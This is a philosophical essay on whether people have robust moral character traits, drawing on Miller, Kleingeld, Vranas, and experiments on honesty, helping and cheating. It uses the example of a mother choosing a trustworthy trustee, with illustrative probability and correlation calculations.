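Aristotelians would place such a person somewhere on the scale of virtuous, continent, incontinent and vicious people, on which only the virtuous and the vicious act wholeheartedly. Miller (2015), in *Aristotle, Contemporary Psychology, and the Space between Virtue and Vice*, gives several reasons for abandoning this scale:

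- Hardly anyone could count as virtuous or vicious. Even a weakly honest person would never feel tempted to cheat, however large and safe the gain.
- Self-control varies between areas of life. Someone who cannot resist dessert may pay every penny of tax.
- The scale has no place for Huckleberry Finn, who helps a runaway slave although he believes it is wrong.
- People vary too much even within one area. Miller imagines Larry, who over a year ignores most chances to help, always helps in a few kinds of situation and is unpredictable in others. His motives are usually selfish but sometimes altruistic.

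Miller grants that Aristotle's own view was subtler. Aristotle applied the types mainly to bodily pleasures, and on Miller's reading he put a fifth type, "the Many", between the incontinent and the vicious. The Many have bad values and bad desires but can still improve. Miller thinks this description is too harsh for most people today, because they already believe they ought to help others and often do so out of empathy.

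He proposes three categories: virtue, mixed character and vice. Each comes in degrees, and people can move from one to another. He also drops the requirement that virtue be wholehearted, so an honest person may feel tempted, and may occasionally give in when a situation is very demanding.

An Aristotelian could answer that Larry is continent on some occasions and incontinent on others. That may describe each act correctly, but we can't use it to predict his next one. To do that, we can at least look for the triggers Miller lists.

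A more serious objection resembles Montmarquet's point that character shows best in people's own projects. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks a devoted mother who runs a homeless shelter would still be compassionate if she rarely did the minor favours for strangers that most of the experiments measure. Better evidence against widespread compassion would be, for example, a finding that parents comfort their children mainly to relieve guilt about something else. The reviewer found no such research in Miller's book.

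The same reviewer questions Miller's explanation of the guilt experiments. Perhaps guilt makes people pay more attention to how they affect others, so that they notice the candy and then help out of ordinary concern. If so, their motives are better than Miller thinks. We could still predict that guilty people will help more often, but drawing people's attention to the problem in some other way might have the same effect.

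### Could most people simply have vices?

In *Consistent egoists and situation managers*, Kleingeld (2015) imagines a politician who believes in helping people in need but helps them only when cameras are present. A situationist might credit her with a local trait of helping in front of cameras. But if she always does what serves her own interests, she has a global trait, egoism. She seems inconsistent only to someone who expects her to be either consistently kind or consistently cruel.

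Cowardice and moral laziness can produce similar patterns, since a coward does the right thing when it requires no courage and a lazy person does it when it is easy. Bates and Kleingeld (2018), in *Virtue, Vice, and Situationism*, suggest that such vices may be widespread. People who have them need not wish anyone harm, so situationists cannot rule them out by showing that Milgram's volunteers were not sadists.

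This suggestion fits several experimental results. A volunteer who fears confrontation will find it easier to disobey an experimenter who gives orders by telephone. One who likes to leave responsibility to others cannot easily do so when two experimenters disagree. In a 1974 study by Clark and Word, when the situation was clear and safe, nearly everyone helped a man who seemed to have had an electric shock, but fewer did when it was ambiguous or dangerous.

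Kleingeld does not claim to have shown that most people have these vices. She thinks different vices may explain different people's behaviour, and that only studies following the same people over time could settle the matter. Without such studies, it is easy to find a vice that would explain almost any result after the fact.

Another difficulty is that philosophers use the word "vice" in different senses. Schuster, in *The Moral Psychology of Vice*, explains that for Aristotle an incontinent person recognises and regrets their wrongdoing, while a vicious person does not. By that standard, Milgram's distressed volunteers were not vicious. Kleingeld uses the word more broadly, for lasting moral failings that may coexist with good values.

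On that broader use, her view comes close to Miller's. In *Mixed versus Moderate Traits*, Bates (2014) argues that the evidence does not require anything as radical as mixed traits. But selfishness alone does not easily explain why imagining Carol's feelings more than doubled the offers of help. The tendencies that Bates and Kleingeld count as vices can also have good effects. In *Is Situationism All Bad News?*, Luke Russell (2009) points out that fear of embarrassment often motivates people to do the right thing. For example, the fear that stops a bystander from helping might also stop a trustee from signing improper accounts that his colleagues will read.

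The two accounts differ most clearly about whether people will make a sacrifice to help someone when nobody will see or reward it. If most people are simply selfish, few will do so, even for someone whose suffering they vividly imagine. Miller would expect empathy to make people considerably more likely to help.

### One trait or a bundle?

The disposition to help when guilty is much broader than a tendency to help after finding a dime, because it depends on a state of mind that many different events can produce. Guilt about a camera made people more likely to help a shopper who had nothing to do with the camera. Doris could reply that "helpful when guilty" is just another local trait, but the disposition's breadth counts against that reply.

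It may also avoid Webber's objection that an inventory of narrow traits would be too long to use. For example, a bad mood raised helping in one of Weyant's conditions and sharply lowered it in another, but one rule about seeking relief covers all four rows of the table.

It is less clear why all these dispositions should count as one trait. Miller holds that a character trait is identical to a cluster of dispositions to form particular beliefs and desires, a view called reductivism. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* presents a dilemma for reductivists, who have to explain why certain dispositions make up generosity rather than some other trait. An explanation that mentions generosity is circular, and one that doesn't will have counterexamples.

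The critics illustrate this with Miller's account of generosity, on which generous people give what is of value to them, mainly for the sake of others, and give more than morality requires. Yet Sergio, a restaurant owner who regularly gives away sums too small to matter to him, seems generous. So does Mother Teresa, who believed that serving the poor was her duty. Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House* appears to meet all three conditions, but she devotes herself to distant charities while her children go hungry.

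Miller could reply that Mother Teresa did more than morality required, whatever she believed. He also offered his conditions as necessary for generosity, not sufficient. But he would still need to say what Mrs Jellyby lacks.

The critics prefer to start with the trait and its goal. They describe a desert monk who usually fasted strictly but had eaten with six visitors in one day and was ready to eat with a seventh. He seems temperate because he controls his appetite both when he fasts and when he sets fasting aside for his guests, though he would look greedy if judged by a list of moderate eating habits.

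This is a plausible account of what unifies a virtue, but it does not support treating a mixed trait as a single trait. Larry helps some people to relieve guilt, others to keep up a good mood and others because he cares about them, so no single goal unites his dispositions. If a trait needs a single goal, Larry has several traits. Miller could accept this without giving up his forecasts, since each disposition would still work across many outward situations. But to predict what Larry will do in a new situation, we would have to know which of his motives it will arouse, whereas we can predict what the monk will do from his one overall aim.

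### Predicting people who are neither good nor bad

Miller predicts that people with the helping trait will probably give moderate help when something triggers the trait, and probably won't when nothing does. The experiments give an idea of how accurate such forecasts are. Suppose half the people in the candy experiment feel guilty. If we predict that they will speak up and the others won't, we will be right 70 per cent of the time:

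(0.55 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.70

We would be right 65 per cent of the time if we predicted that nobody would speak up, so knowing about the guilt helps only a little. Knowing which half of the students imagined Carol's feelings helps much more, because it lets us predict correctly 69 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent if we predict that everyone will help.

These forecasts do not distinguish one person from another. If nearly everyone has the same mixed trait, knowing that two trustees both have it does not help the mother choose between them. Doris could make the same forecasts by observing what most people do when they feel guilty. To compare the trustees, the mother would need to know how strong each disposition is in each man, and experiments that compare groups do not measure that.

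Miller's account is still useful because it suggests when an ordinary person will fail. He thinks cheating follows a similar pattern. Most people believe that cheating is wrong and want to see themselves as honest, but they also want to cheat when they have much more to gain than to lose. His main example of how these motives interact is a 2008 experiment by Mazar and colleagues, in which people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat. The example is weak because Verschuere and colleagues repeated the study in many laboratories and reported in 2018 that they could not reproduce the effect.

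If the general picture is right, the mother can expect an ordinary trustee to keep good accounts while somebody checks them, and perhaps to inflate his expenses a little when nobody does. He is most likely to take a large sum if he can call it a loan and avoid thinking about what it will do to her son. She could require him to explain every withdrawal to the boy in writing. That might make an average trustee more honest, and it doesn't depend on his being a good man. She can be less sure of him in a crisis where his reasons for taking the money seem good enough to put in the letter.

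## How consistent moral conduct is across situations

To find out whether one trustee is more honest than another, researchers have to give the same people several chances to behave badly and see whether those who resist one temptation also resist the next. Experiments that compare groups cannot show this.

### Schoolchildren with a chance to cheat

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May ran the best-known study of this kind for the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University, and published it as *Studies in Deceit* (1928). They gave more than 8,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one kind of test, children marked their own papers from an answer key, unaware that the researchers had already recorded their answers. In another, they had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which hardly anyone can do well without peeping. They could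 also cheat at party games, exaggerate their athletic results or keep coins that came with a puzzle.

The average correlation between different kinds of honesty test is usually given as about 0.23. A correlation of 0 would mean that honesty on one test was unrelated to honesty on another, and 1 would mean that they went together perfectly. The correlation was much higher, around 0.7, when children had repeated chances to do the same thing, such as copying from an answer key.

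If half the children cheat on each of two tests and the correlation is 0.23, about 62 per cent of those who cheat on the first test will cheat on the second, compared with 38 per cent of those who don't. With a correlation of 0.7, the figures are 85 and 15 per cent.

Situationists have good reason to cite this study, because a child's conduct in earlier exams predicts copying in the next exam much better than the child's behaviour at a party does. But if all traits were as narrow as Doris suggests, and unrelated to one another, the correlation between different tests should be close to zero. The correlation of 0.23 is weak, but across thousands of children it isn't due to chance. The psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963 and found some general tendency towards honesty, though much of the variation was specific to particular tests.

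The underlying dispositions also overlap more than the figure of 0.23 suggests, because a single short test measures any disposition imperfectly. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a test's reliability is roughly its correlation with a repetition of itself. If both reliabilities are 0.7, the corrected figure is 0.23 / 0.7, or about 0.33, which is still far from the unity that Aristotle expected of a virtue.

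### Mischel's ceiling and the power of situations

In *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel argued that results like these were typical. Whether researchers compared behaviour in two situations or used a personality questionnaire to predict behaviour, the correlation was rarely much above 0.30. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.30 leaves 91 per cent unexplained. Many readers concluded that the situation must explain the rest.

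David Funder and Daniel Ozer tested that conclusion in 1983. Social psychologists had usually reported whether a change of situation made a statistically significant difference, not how large a correlation it produced. Funder and Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments, including Milgram's and the seminary study, into correlations of roughly 0.36 to 0.42, only modestly higher than Mischel's ceiling for traits. Whether a student was in a hurry therefore also leaves most of the variation in helping unexplained.

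This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks situations are strong and traits weak, but it gives defenders of character only limited support. Character does not account for everything that hurry fails to explain, because chance, mood and other features of the situation also contribute. The size of a situational effect also depends on how drastically the experimenter changes the situation. Doris's main complaint was that people abandon someone in distress for poor reasons, which remains troubling whatever the correlation.

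Traits may also matter more for some kinds of behaviour than others. According to the textbook excerpt in W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, how loudly people talk and how much they gesture vary less between situations than goal-directed behaviour, such as trying to impress someone. Cheating is goal-directed, so honesty may be harder to explain as a broad trait than talkativeness.

### Averaging over many occasions

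Epstein replied to Mischel in two papers, published in 1979 and 1980, the first modestly subtitled "On predicting most of the people much of the time". He argued that psychologists had been trying to predict single acts when they should have been predicting a person's average behaviour over many acts. A single act reflects the person's general tendency, but also accidents such as a bad night's sleep, a misread question or an unusually strong temptation. These accidents tend to cancel out in the average.

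The effect of averaging follows from a standard formula. Suppose that any two acts correlate at *r* on average, and that we score a person on *k* occasions. The reliability of the total, meaning its expected correlation with a similar total from *k* new occasions, is:

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.23 and nine occasions, this gives:

9 × 0.23 / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 2.07 / 2.84 ≈ 0.73

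So weakly related acts can add up to a score that predicts another such score well. Predicting one new act is a different matter. The correlation between the score and a single new act is:

√*r* × √reliability = 0.48 × 0.85 ≈ 0.41

As *k* grows, reliability approaches 1, but √*r* does not change. Even an endless record could not raise the correlation above 0.48, because the next act will also depend on accidents that no past record contains.

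| Occasions observed | Correlation with a total from as many new occasions | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Suppose the mother has observed two trustees on nine occasions each and their scores follow a normal distribution. The trustee with the better record will also have the better average over the next nine occasions about 76 per cent of the time, but will behave better on any single occasion only about 63 per cent of the time. With an unlimited record, the single-occasion figure would rise to 66 per cent.

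Given the same value of *r*, Epstein was therefore right that people's average conduct is much more predictable than Mischel's ceiling suggests, and situationists were right that this does little to help predict single acts.

The calculation assumes that the new occasions resemble the old ones as much as the old ones resembled each other. A child's honesty on nine classroom tests may predict honesty on the next nine, but it is a poor guide to what the child will do when a friend asks for help with a theft. Averaging also discards any if-then profile, meaning a stable pattern of acting one way in one kind of situation and differently in another.

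A reliable average also doesn't have to come from a single trait. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) compares moral goodness with socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and occupation without treating it as a hidden quality that causes all three. A person's moral average could likewise summarize many separate dispositions. Sun and Schwitzgebel reject the strongest forms of situationism but point out that such a summary could exist even if situationism were true. The mother could use such a summary to choose a trustee without settling whether he has a trait called honesty.

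### Wide variation around a steady average

William Fleeson, a personality psychologist, asked people going about their ordinary lives to report several times a day how they had been behaving. He found that each person's behaviour over a week or two forms a distribution. Extraverts are sometimes quiet and shy people are sometimes talkative, but their distributions centre on different points. Fleeson holds that a trait is such a distribution, so it includes the variation as well as the average.

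He and Patrick Gallagher later combined many studies of this kind. *How Stable, Really?* reports that behaviour varied more within one person than between people, and that the typical individual "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". But people's scores on personality questionnaires still predicted their average behaviour, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.56.

More recently, *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* found that differences between people accounted for 31 to 55 per cent of the variation in daily behaviours, depending on the trait, and 54 to 67 per cent of the variation in experiences. People's average experiences in one week correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with their averages in the next.

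The formula for averaging shows why these figures are compatible. If 31 per cent of the variation lies between people, two reports from the same person will correlate at about 0.31, and an average of 20 reports will have a reliability of 0.90. Someone can therefore vary a good deal from hour to hour and still have almost the same average every week.

*Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* applied Fleeson's approach to moral qualities by studying 24 character strengths. Participants recorded each day how far they had shown each strength, and for 18 of the 24, the daily averages correlated strongly with questionnaire scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures are self-reports. A man who thinks of himself as kind may report being kind on both, even if his family would disagree.

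*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) analysed people's writing instead of questionnaire answers. It used three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's posts drawn from different communities. A language model scored the posts on 26 scales covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Differences between users accounted for only 26 to 28 per cent of the variation in scores, which is close to Hartshorne and May's 0.23.

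The resemblance may be a coincidence. Harry and colleagues scored each post in two ways, and the two scores for the same scale correlated at only 0.06 on average. The remaining 72 to 74 per cent therefore includes measurement error as well as real changes in the person. The scales also describe how people come across in writing, and someone can sound anxious in one forum and confident in another while being equally honest in both.

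### Moral behaviour overheard

Peter Meindl and colleagues observed in *A foundation beam for studying morality from a personological point of view* (2015) that psychologists had done little research on personality and moral life, perhaps because they still doubted that moral traits are robust. Bollich, Doris and colleagues helped to fill this gap with *Eavesdropping on Character* (2015), in which 186 people carried a small recorder for one or two weekends. The recorder switched itself on for less than a minute at a time. Three assistants listened to each of the 19,063 recordings that contained speech and noted whether the wearer did any of 14 things, such as apologising, offering help, showing sympathy, bragging or blaming someone.

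People differed widely. On average they expressed gratitude in 3.2 per cent of the recordings, but one woman did so in 17.5 per cent, and 16 people never did. They criticised others in 4.6 per cent of the recordings on average, but one woman did so in 22.2 per cent.

These differences lasted. Among 73 adults who wore the recorder on two weekends about ten weeks apart, the average correlation between a behaviour's frequency on the first weekend and on the second was 0.52. In a group of only 11 patients with arthritis, the average correlation over four weeks was 0.47. Bollich and colleagues compared these behaviours with morally neutral habits of speech, such as how often people use prepositions, and found that the neutral habits were no more stable.

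Some of the figures need caution, though. In the larger group, offers of help had a stability of 0.83, but the assistants agreed poorly about what counted as one, with a reliability of 0.27. The same assistants coded both of a person's weekends, so a generous coder could have made the same people look helpful twice. The figure for apologies, 0.84, is safer because the assistants agreed almost perfectly about them. Gratitude was also easy to recognise, but its stability was only 0.05.

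The correlations between different behaviours matter more for the dispute about global traits, and they were modest, averaging 0.26 in size. Someone who often thanks people may still criticise them often. Bollich and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test consistency across situations. People may have behaved similarly on both weekends because they spent both at home with the same spouse. Doris and Harman, who never denied that traits are stable, could accept these findings.

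People also help create the situations that keep their behaviour stable. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* (Houdek, Bahník and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments in which 2,124 participants could choose between two similar tasks. Only one task allowed them to lie for money, and those who chose it claimed more successes. Most experiments assign people to situations at random, which is the right way to measure a situation's effect but hides the consistency that comes from people choosing their own situations. The mother might learn something from whether a candidate asks that nobody check the accounts.

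### Who lies for money

Hartshorne and May compared very different temptations, which the psychologist Isabel Thielmann thinks made people look less consistent than they are. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (2024), Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues instead gave 1,916 people three tasks with the same basic structure, up to three years apart. In each task, participants could gain by claiming to have won something, such as a coin toss, when only they knew the truth. The reward was either money or escape from tedious work, and its size varied.

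The researchers could not tell whether any particular participant had lied, which makes it surprising that they could measure consistency at all. Invented figures show how this is possible. Suppose everybody tosses a fair coin in two separate tasks, and 30 per cent of people lie whenever they lose. In each task, 65 per cent will claim a win: the half who really won and 30 per cent of the other half. If the same people are ready to lie both times, they will all claim two wins, and so will a quarter of the honest majority by luck:

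0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.475

If 30 per cent of people are ready to lie in the second task, regardless of who lied in the first, only 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42 per cent, will claim two wins. If more than 42 per cent claim two wins, that is evidence that the same people are lying in both tasks.

Thielmann and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model and found strong consistency in most cases. The disposition persisted over several years even when the task and reward changed, which is hard to reconcile with traits as narrow as helping only after finding a dime. The finding also partly answers Sreenivasan's complaint about construal, since anyone who claims a win after losing presumably knows that the claim is false.

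But the three tasks resemble one another far more than copying in an exam resembles stealing coins. In each, participants could lie privately and without risk to a researcher they would never meet. Doris could call readiness to tell such lies a local trait, though a fairly broad one. The proverb in the headline of the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* goes beyond the evidence, and the article quotes Thielmann's own warning that one has to be careful about generalising from one situation to another.

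If people differ in honesty, a questionnaire might predict who will lie. The most successful so far measures Honesty-Humility, one of six dimensions in a widely used model of personality. Low scorers tend to be greedy and willing to exploit others. In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2025) compared it with many other scales, using two tasks in which 1,916 people could lie for gain. Several measures of agreeableness also predicted dishonesty, but none improved the prediction once a person's Honesty-Humility score was known.

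*How often do you cheat?*, by contrast, gave 63 people three tasks and found no difference in Honesty-Humility between those who cheated and those who didn't. A study that small has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, so its null result is weak evidence against a finding from a sample of 1,916.

Knowing people's goals may further improve predictions of their conduct. *Uncovering the motivational core of Honesty-Humility* distinguishes goals that favour honesty from goals that favour dishonesty, and finds that the latter predict actual dishonest behaviour better than trait questionnaires alone. The two kinds of goal were only moderately opposed, so some people have both, which fits Miller's account of cheating.

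It is less clear how closely lying and cheating go together, partly because many experiments do not separate them. *Disentangling Dishonesty* separates them with a 90-second typing test. People can cheat by pasting a string of characters they are supposed to type, or lie afterwards about how many strings they typed. Observers judged the two about equally unethical but thought cheaters were more likely to lose their pay. So a person who would lie but not cheat may fear the penalty rather than have a special scruple about cheating. This difference matters to the mother because a scruple would still restrain her trustee after the auditor resigned.

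### Ranking people and judging them

All these correlations describe how people compare with one another. Sun and Schwitzgebel likewise define their imaginary moralometer as an instrument that could correctly identify which of two people is more moral. But virtue is an absolute standard, so being more honest than most of one's neighbours is not enough if the neighbours are dishonest.

As the example of ten people facing easy and hard temptations showed, people can keep the same rank across situations even when all of them usually fail under pressure. Conversely, if every child in a school is honest 98 per cent of the time and the lapses are random, the correlation between tests will be zero, although all the children are admirably honest. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show how common virtue is.

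Even the correlation and the overall rate of honesty together leave the question open, as these two imaginary schools show.

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 30% never cheat; 70% are honest half the time | 50% are honest 88% of the time; 50% are honest 42% of the time |
| Honest acts overall | 65% | 65% |
| Correlation between two tests | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Pupils with a clean record after 20 tests | 30% | 4% |

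School A has many pupils who are perfectly honest, at least on tests of this kind, and School B has none. A researcher who gave each child only two tests could not tell the schools apart. To see the difference, the researcher would have to follow the same children long enough to count how many never cheat.

Defenders of the rarity reply need evidence that some people keep behaving well for longer than chance would explain. They don't need a high average correlation between situations, because a small virtuous minority would hardly affect it. *How often do you cheat?* found participants who were honest in all three tasks, but three tasks are too few to provide that evidence. Someone with an 88 per cent chance of being honest in each task has a 68 per cent chance of being honest in all three.

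People are honest more often than the talk of inconsistency might suggest. In the typing experiments, only 19 to 36 per cent of those who could exaggerate their performance did so. In *The science of honesty*, Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) conclude from fifteen years of research that people are rather honest, but not always. Many of those who lie take less than they could, and a significant fraction of people will not lie even for €150.

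These rates also depend on the circumstances, as they did in the 1920s. TIME reported on a series of tests that May gave to 245 pupils at a Manhattan school. When teachers watched so closely that cheating was practically impossible, 3 per cent still cheated, and pupils who were willing to cheat did so once the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. An exam under close supervision is therefore not a diagnostic situation.

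### What a long record leaves uncertain

On this evidence, a mother choosing between two trustees should prefer the one with the better record over many occasions, giving most weight to occasions that resemble the work he will do for her. She should still expect to be wrong fairly often about how he will act on any particular day.

She has much less evidence about emergencies. Suppose a trustee has submitted 60 honest accounts in a row. If his chance of cheating on each were 5 per cent, he would still produce such a record about one time in twenty:

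0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

Even for ordinary quarters, a spotless record over fifteen years does not rule out a failure rate of nearly 5 per cent. The calculation does not apply to a quarter in which the auditor has gone and his firm is collapsing, because none of the 60 accounts came from such a quarter.

Research on honesty does not fill this gap. Shalvi and colleagues point out that most experiments study people who act alone and cannot be caught, whereas lies outside the laboratory usually involve other people and some risk of punishment. That risk might keep a trustee honest, but involving other people might not. In one study they describe, participants had to lie together to profit, and about a fifth of the 2,716 people lied as much as they could.

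People also lie more when they have an excuse. In another experiment, people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. They lied more when they could roll three times, even though only the first roll counted, apparently because reporting a number they had seen felt less dishonest. A trustee whose partners all agree that the money is only a loan has both an excuse and the support of others. The stakes would also be far higher than the few dollars in the die experiment.

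## Whether observers can identify a virtuous person

Suppose a friend tells the mother that her trustee is one of the few truly honest people. Defenders of the rarity reply believe such people may exist, but that belief helps her predict what her trustee will do only if someone can identify the honest people.

The rarer a virtue is, the harder it is to rely on a friend's recommendation that someone has it. Suppose 2 per cent of people are honest in the full sense, and the friend recognises all of them but also mistakes one in ten of the others for honest. Out of 1,000 people, the friend would vouch for the 20 who are honest and 98 who are not. About five in six of the people the friend vouched for would lack the virtue, even though the friend judges 90 per cent of people correctly.

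### Vranas on undetectable virtue

In *Against Moral Character Evaluations*, Vranas (2009) argues that we almost never have good grounds for judging a person's overall moral character as good, bad or somewhere in between. This includes our judgements of our mothers and best friends as well as of Gandhi and Hitler. He allows that such judgements may be true, just as someone who feels sure of winning the lottery may win despite having no good reason to feel sure.

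His argument has three premises:

1. Most people are fragmented, meaning that they would behave deplorably in many situations and admirably in many others.
2. What we know about a particular person should hardly ever make much difference to how likely we think it is that they are fragmented.
3. A fragmented person is neither good, bad nor intermediate.

It follows that we should think it likely, of nearly anyone, that none of the three labels fits.

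Vranas supports the first premise with experiments in which most people behaved badly, such as Milgram's, and others in which most behaved well, such as Clark and Word's staged electric shock. But different people took part in each experiment. If 65 per cent of people would fail one test and 70 per cent would pass another, as few as 35 per cent might do both, so a majority on each test does not guarantee that most people are fragmented.

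To support the third premise, he compares a model spouse and parent who is a tyrannical employer with a model employer who is a tyrant at home. It seems odd to call either the better person. Some readers will reply that both are simply bad. The mother can ignore this dispute, because a trustee with a fragmented character endangers the fund whatever we call him.

The second premise matters most to her. Vranas points out that we can easily tell who has green eyes, even though most people do not. He needs the second premise to show that good character is different. He supports it with the weak correlations between people's behaviour in different situations. A 1936 study of 307 college students, for example, compared their punctuality at class, breakfast, church and elsewhere, and found an average correlation of 0.19. He concludes that we should treat a person's acts in different situations as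 roughly independent, like tosses of a coin, where six heads in a row do not help us predict the next four tosses. Like Doris, he thinks we predict our friends' behaviour well only because we keep seeing them in the same few situations.

Vranas also has an answer to Epstein's point about averaging over many acts. Suppose any two acts at school correlate at 0.3, as do any two acts at parties, but an act at school and an act at a party correlate at only 0.1. If we average *K* acts of each kind, the correlation between the averages is:

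*K* × 0.1 / (1 + (*K* − 1) × 0.3)

As *K* grows, this rises towards a limit of one third. Even an unlimited record of a child's honesty at school would leave almost 90 per cent of the variation in honesty at parties unexplained.

Vranas adds that Hartshorne and May's team found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.36 between total scores from many tests. Those totals measured different things (honesty, cooperation, inhibition and persistence), so the low correlations are good evidence against a single quality of overall goodness but weaker evidence against a broad trait of honesty.

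### What ten good acts can show

Weak correlations do not show that a small virtuous minority would be impossible to detect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 per cent of people are virtuous and act well in a certain kind of test 95 per cent of the time, while everyone else does so half the time. If someone acts well in ten such tests, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the person is virtuous:

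0.02 × 0.95¹⁰ / (0.02 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.98 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.93

The ten good acts have raised the probability that the person is virtuous from 2 per cent to about 93 per cent. Yet because so few people in this imaginary population are virtuous, the correlation between any two acts is below 0.02, far weaker than the correlations Vranas cites. So his evidence does not establish that we should treat a long series of acts as independent.

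He could reply that nobody has shown that there is such a minority, and that we hardly ever see anyone face ten tests as hard as these. The second point is the stronger one. If the tests are easier, so that other people also act well 90 per cent of the time, the same ten good acts raise the probability of virtue only to about 3.4 per cent:

0.02 × 0.95¹⁰ / (0.02 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.98 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.034

Reaching a probability of 93 per cent would take about 119 good acts in these easier tests. On these figures, 60 honest quarterly accounts, covering fifteen years, would bring the probability only to 34 per cent. An observer can therefore learn more from a few diagnostic situations, in which most people are tempted to behave badly, than from years of ordinary good conduct.

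A lapse in one of the harder tests is also strong evidence against virtue. Someone who acted well nine times and badly once would have about a 40 per cent chance of being virtuous. If a mother overlooked one unexplained withdrawal because the other nine were in order, she would be ignoring her most useful evidence.

### Why the record must be varied

These calculations leave out local traits. Suppose that each person who is not virtuous has a 20 per cent chance of having a local trait for any given kind of situation. Suppose that someone with the trait acts well there 95 per cent of the time, as a virtuous person would, and that someone without it acts well 50 per cent of the time. Suppose also that having a local trait for one kind of situation does not make a person more likely to have one for another. The value of ten good acts as evidence of virtue then depends on how many kinds of situation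 they come from. The figures in the table are again only illustrative.

| Record | Probability that the person is virtuous |
|---|---|
| Ten good acts in one kind of situation | 9% |
| Five in each of two kinds | 27% |
| Two in each of five kinds | 61% |
| One in each of ten kinds | 71% |

In the first row, the probability that the person is virtuous would stay at about 9 per cent even after a thousand good acts. Virtuous people and people with the right local trait behave identically in that kind of situation, and those with only the local trait are about ten times as common. To tell them apart, an observer has to see them in other kinds of situations.

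Observers can also easily overestimate how varied a record is. The friend may have seen the trustee behave honestly at work, on holiday and over a restaurant bill, but the trustee knew each time that somebody was watching. If he is honest only when others can see him, these occasions are all of one kind. The mother would learn more from a single letter in which he admitted to a client an error in his own favour that nobody else would have found.

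### Whether people who know someone agree

A single observer is unlikely to have such a varied record, but several people might have one between them. The trustee's sister, business partner and neighbour see him in different settings. If they all independently came to the same view of him, that would be some evidence of a broad trait.

Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* uses agreement of this kind to defend everyday judgements of character. Westra argues mainly against Miller, who thinks that most people have mixed traits and that we wrongly describe them as virtuous or vicious. If Miller is right, Westra says, we are like doctors who know of only two viruses, both rare, when most of their patients have a third. The third virus sometimes produces a symptom of the first and sometimes one of the second, so different doctors would give the same patient different diagnoses.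 On Miller's view, people should likewise disagree about who is kind or honest, and situationists should expect disagreement too.

People agree to some extent about a person's moral character. Westra cites studies of well-acquainted college students in which self-ratings of Honesty-Humility correlated at 0.52 to 0.54 with ratings by others. Honesty-Humility is the personality dimension that best predicts lying for money. He also relies on *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, in which Helzer, Furr and colleagues collected ratings of 173 people from 493 of their friends, relatives and other acquaintances. The correlations below show how far the ratings agreed.

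| Trait | Person's own rating and an acquaintance's | Two acquaintances' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Overall moral character | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Temperance | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Compassion | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Honesty | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Helzer and colleagues also compared profiles, meaning a person's relative strengths and weaknesses, such as being more compassionate than temperate. Westra emphasises these more impressive results, in which profiles correlated at 0.73 between self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings, and at 0.66 between two acquaintances' ratings. But raters scored most people higher for compassion than for temperance, so two profiles would look alike even if they described different people. When Helzer and colleagues removed the average person's profile, the correlations fell to 0.32 and 0.30.

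Acquaintances agreed least about honesty, perhaps because dishonesty is hard to see. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that an observer has to know the truth and also notice that someone is misrepresenting it, whereas a lack of compassion is harder to hide. Asking more people helps only to a limited extent. The formula for averaging ratings implies that the combined honesty ratings of five acquaintances would correlate at about 0.33 with those of another five, compared with 0.61 for overall moral character.

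Agreement about overall moral character also varied between groups. It was 0.36 among acquaintances of people from the local community, but only 0.08 among acquaintances of students. Helzer and colleagues suggest that young people's character may be less settled, or that parents and college friends knew the students at different stages of their lives.

### What the agreement is about

Acquaintances might agree about a person's character because they share a stereotype or simply like the person. Helzer and colleagues adjusted for how much the raters liked the people they rated, and it made little difference. Westra has two replies to the stereotype explanation. Observers agree more as they get to know someone better, when they should need stereotypes less, and their ratings predict how fairly the person divides money in an experiment.

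Observers therefore seem to detect something real, but it is less clear that this is virtue, because the correlations show only that they rank people in a similar order. In an example Vranas invents, 70 per cent of people are fragmented and 21 per cent are intermediate, so at most 9 per cent are good, and someone better than 80 per cent of people may still not be good. Similarly, a university that knew who was the best of this year's philosophers might still hire nobody if it learned that none of them was any good.

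Acquaintances seem to judge morality by a low standard, since they gave people an average of 4.56 for general morality on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters this generous may be able to rank their friends, but they are unlikely to identify the best 2 per cent. The people being rated had also nominated their raters. Sun and Schwitzgebel say the ideal informant would know you well but not particularly like you, and few people know anyone like that. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports that well-acquainted people judged each other's moral character reasonably accurately but tended to assume it resembled their own, so an honest mother may think too well of her trustee.

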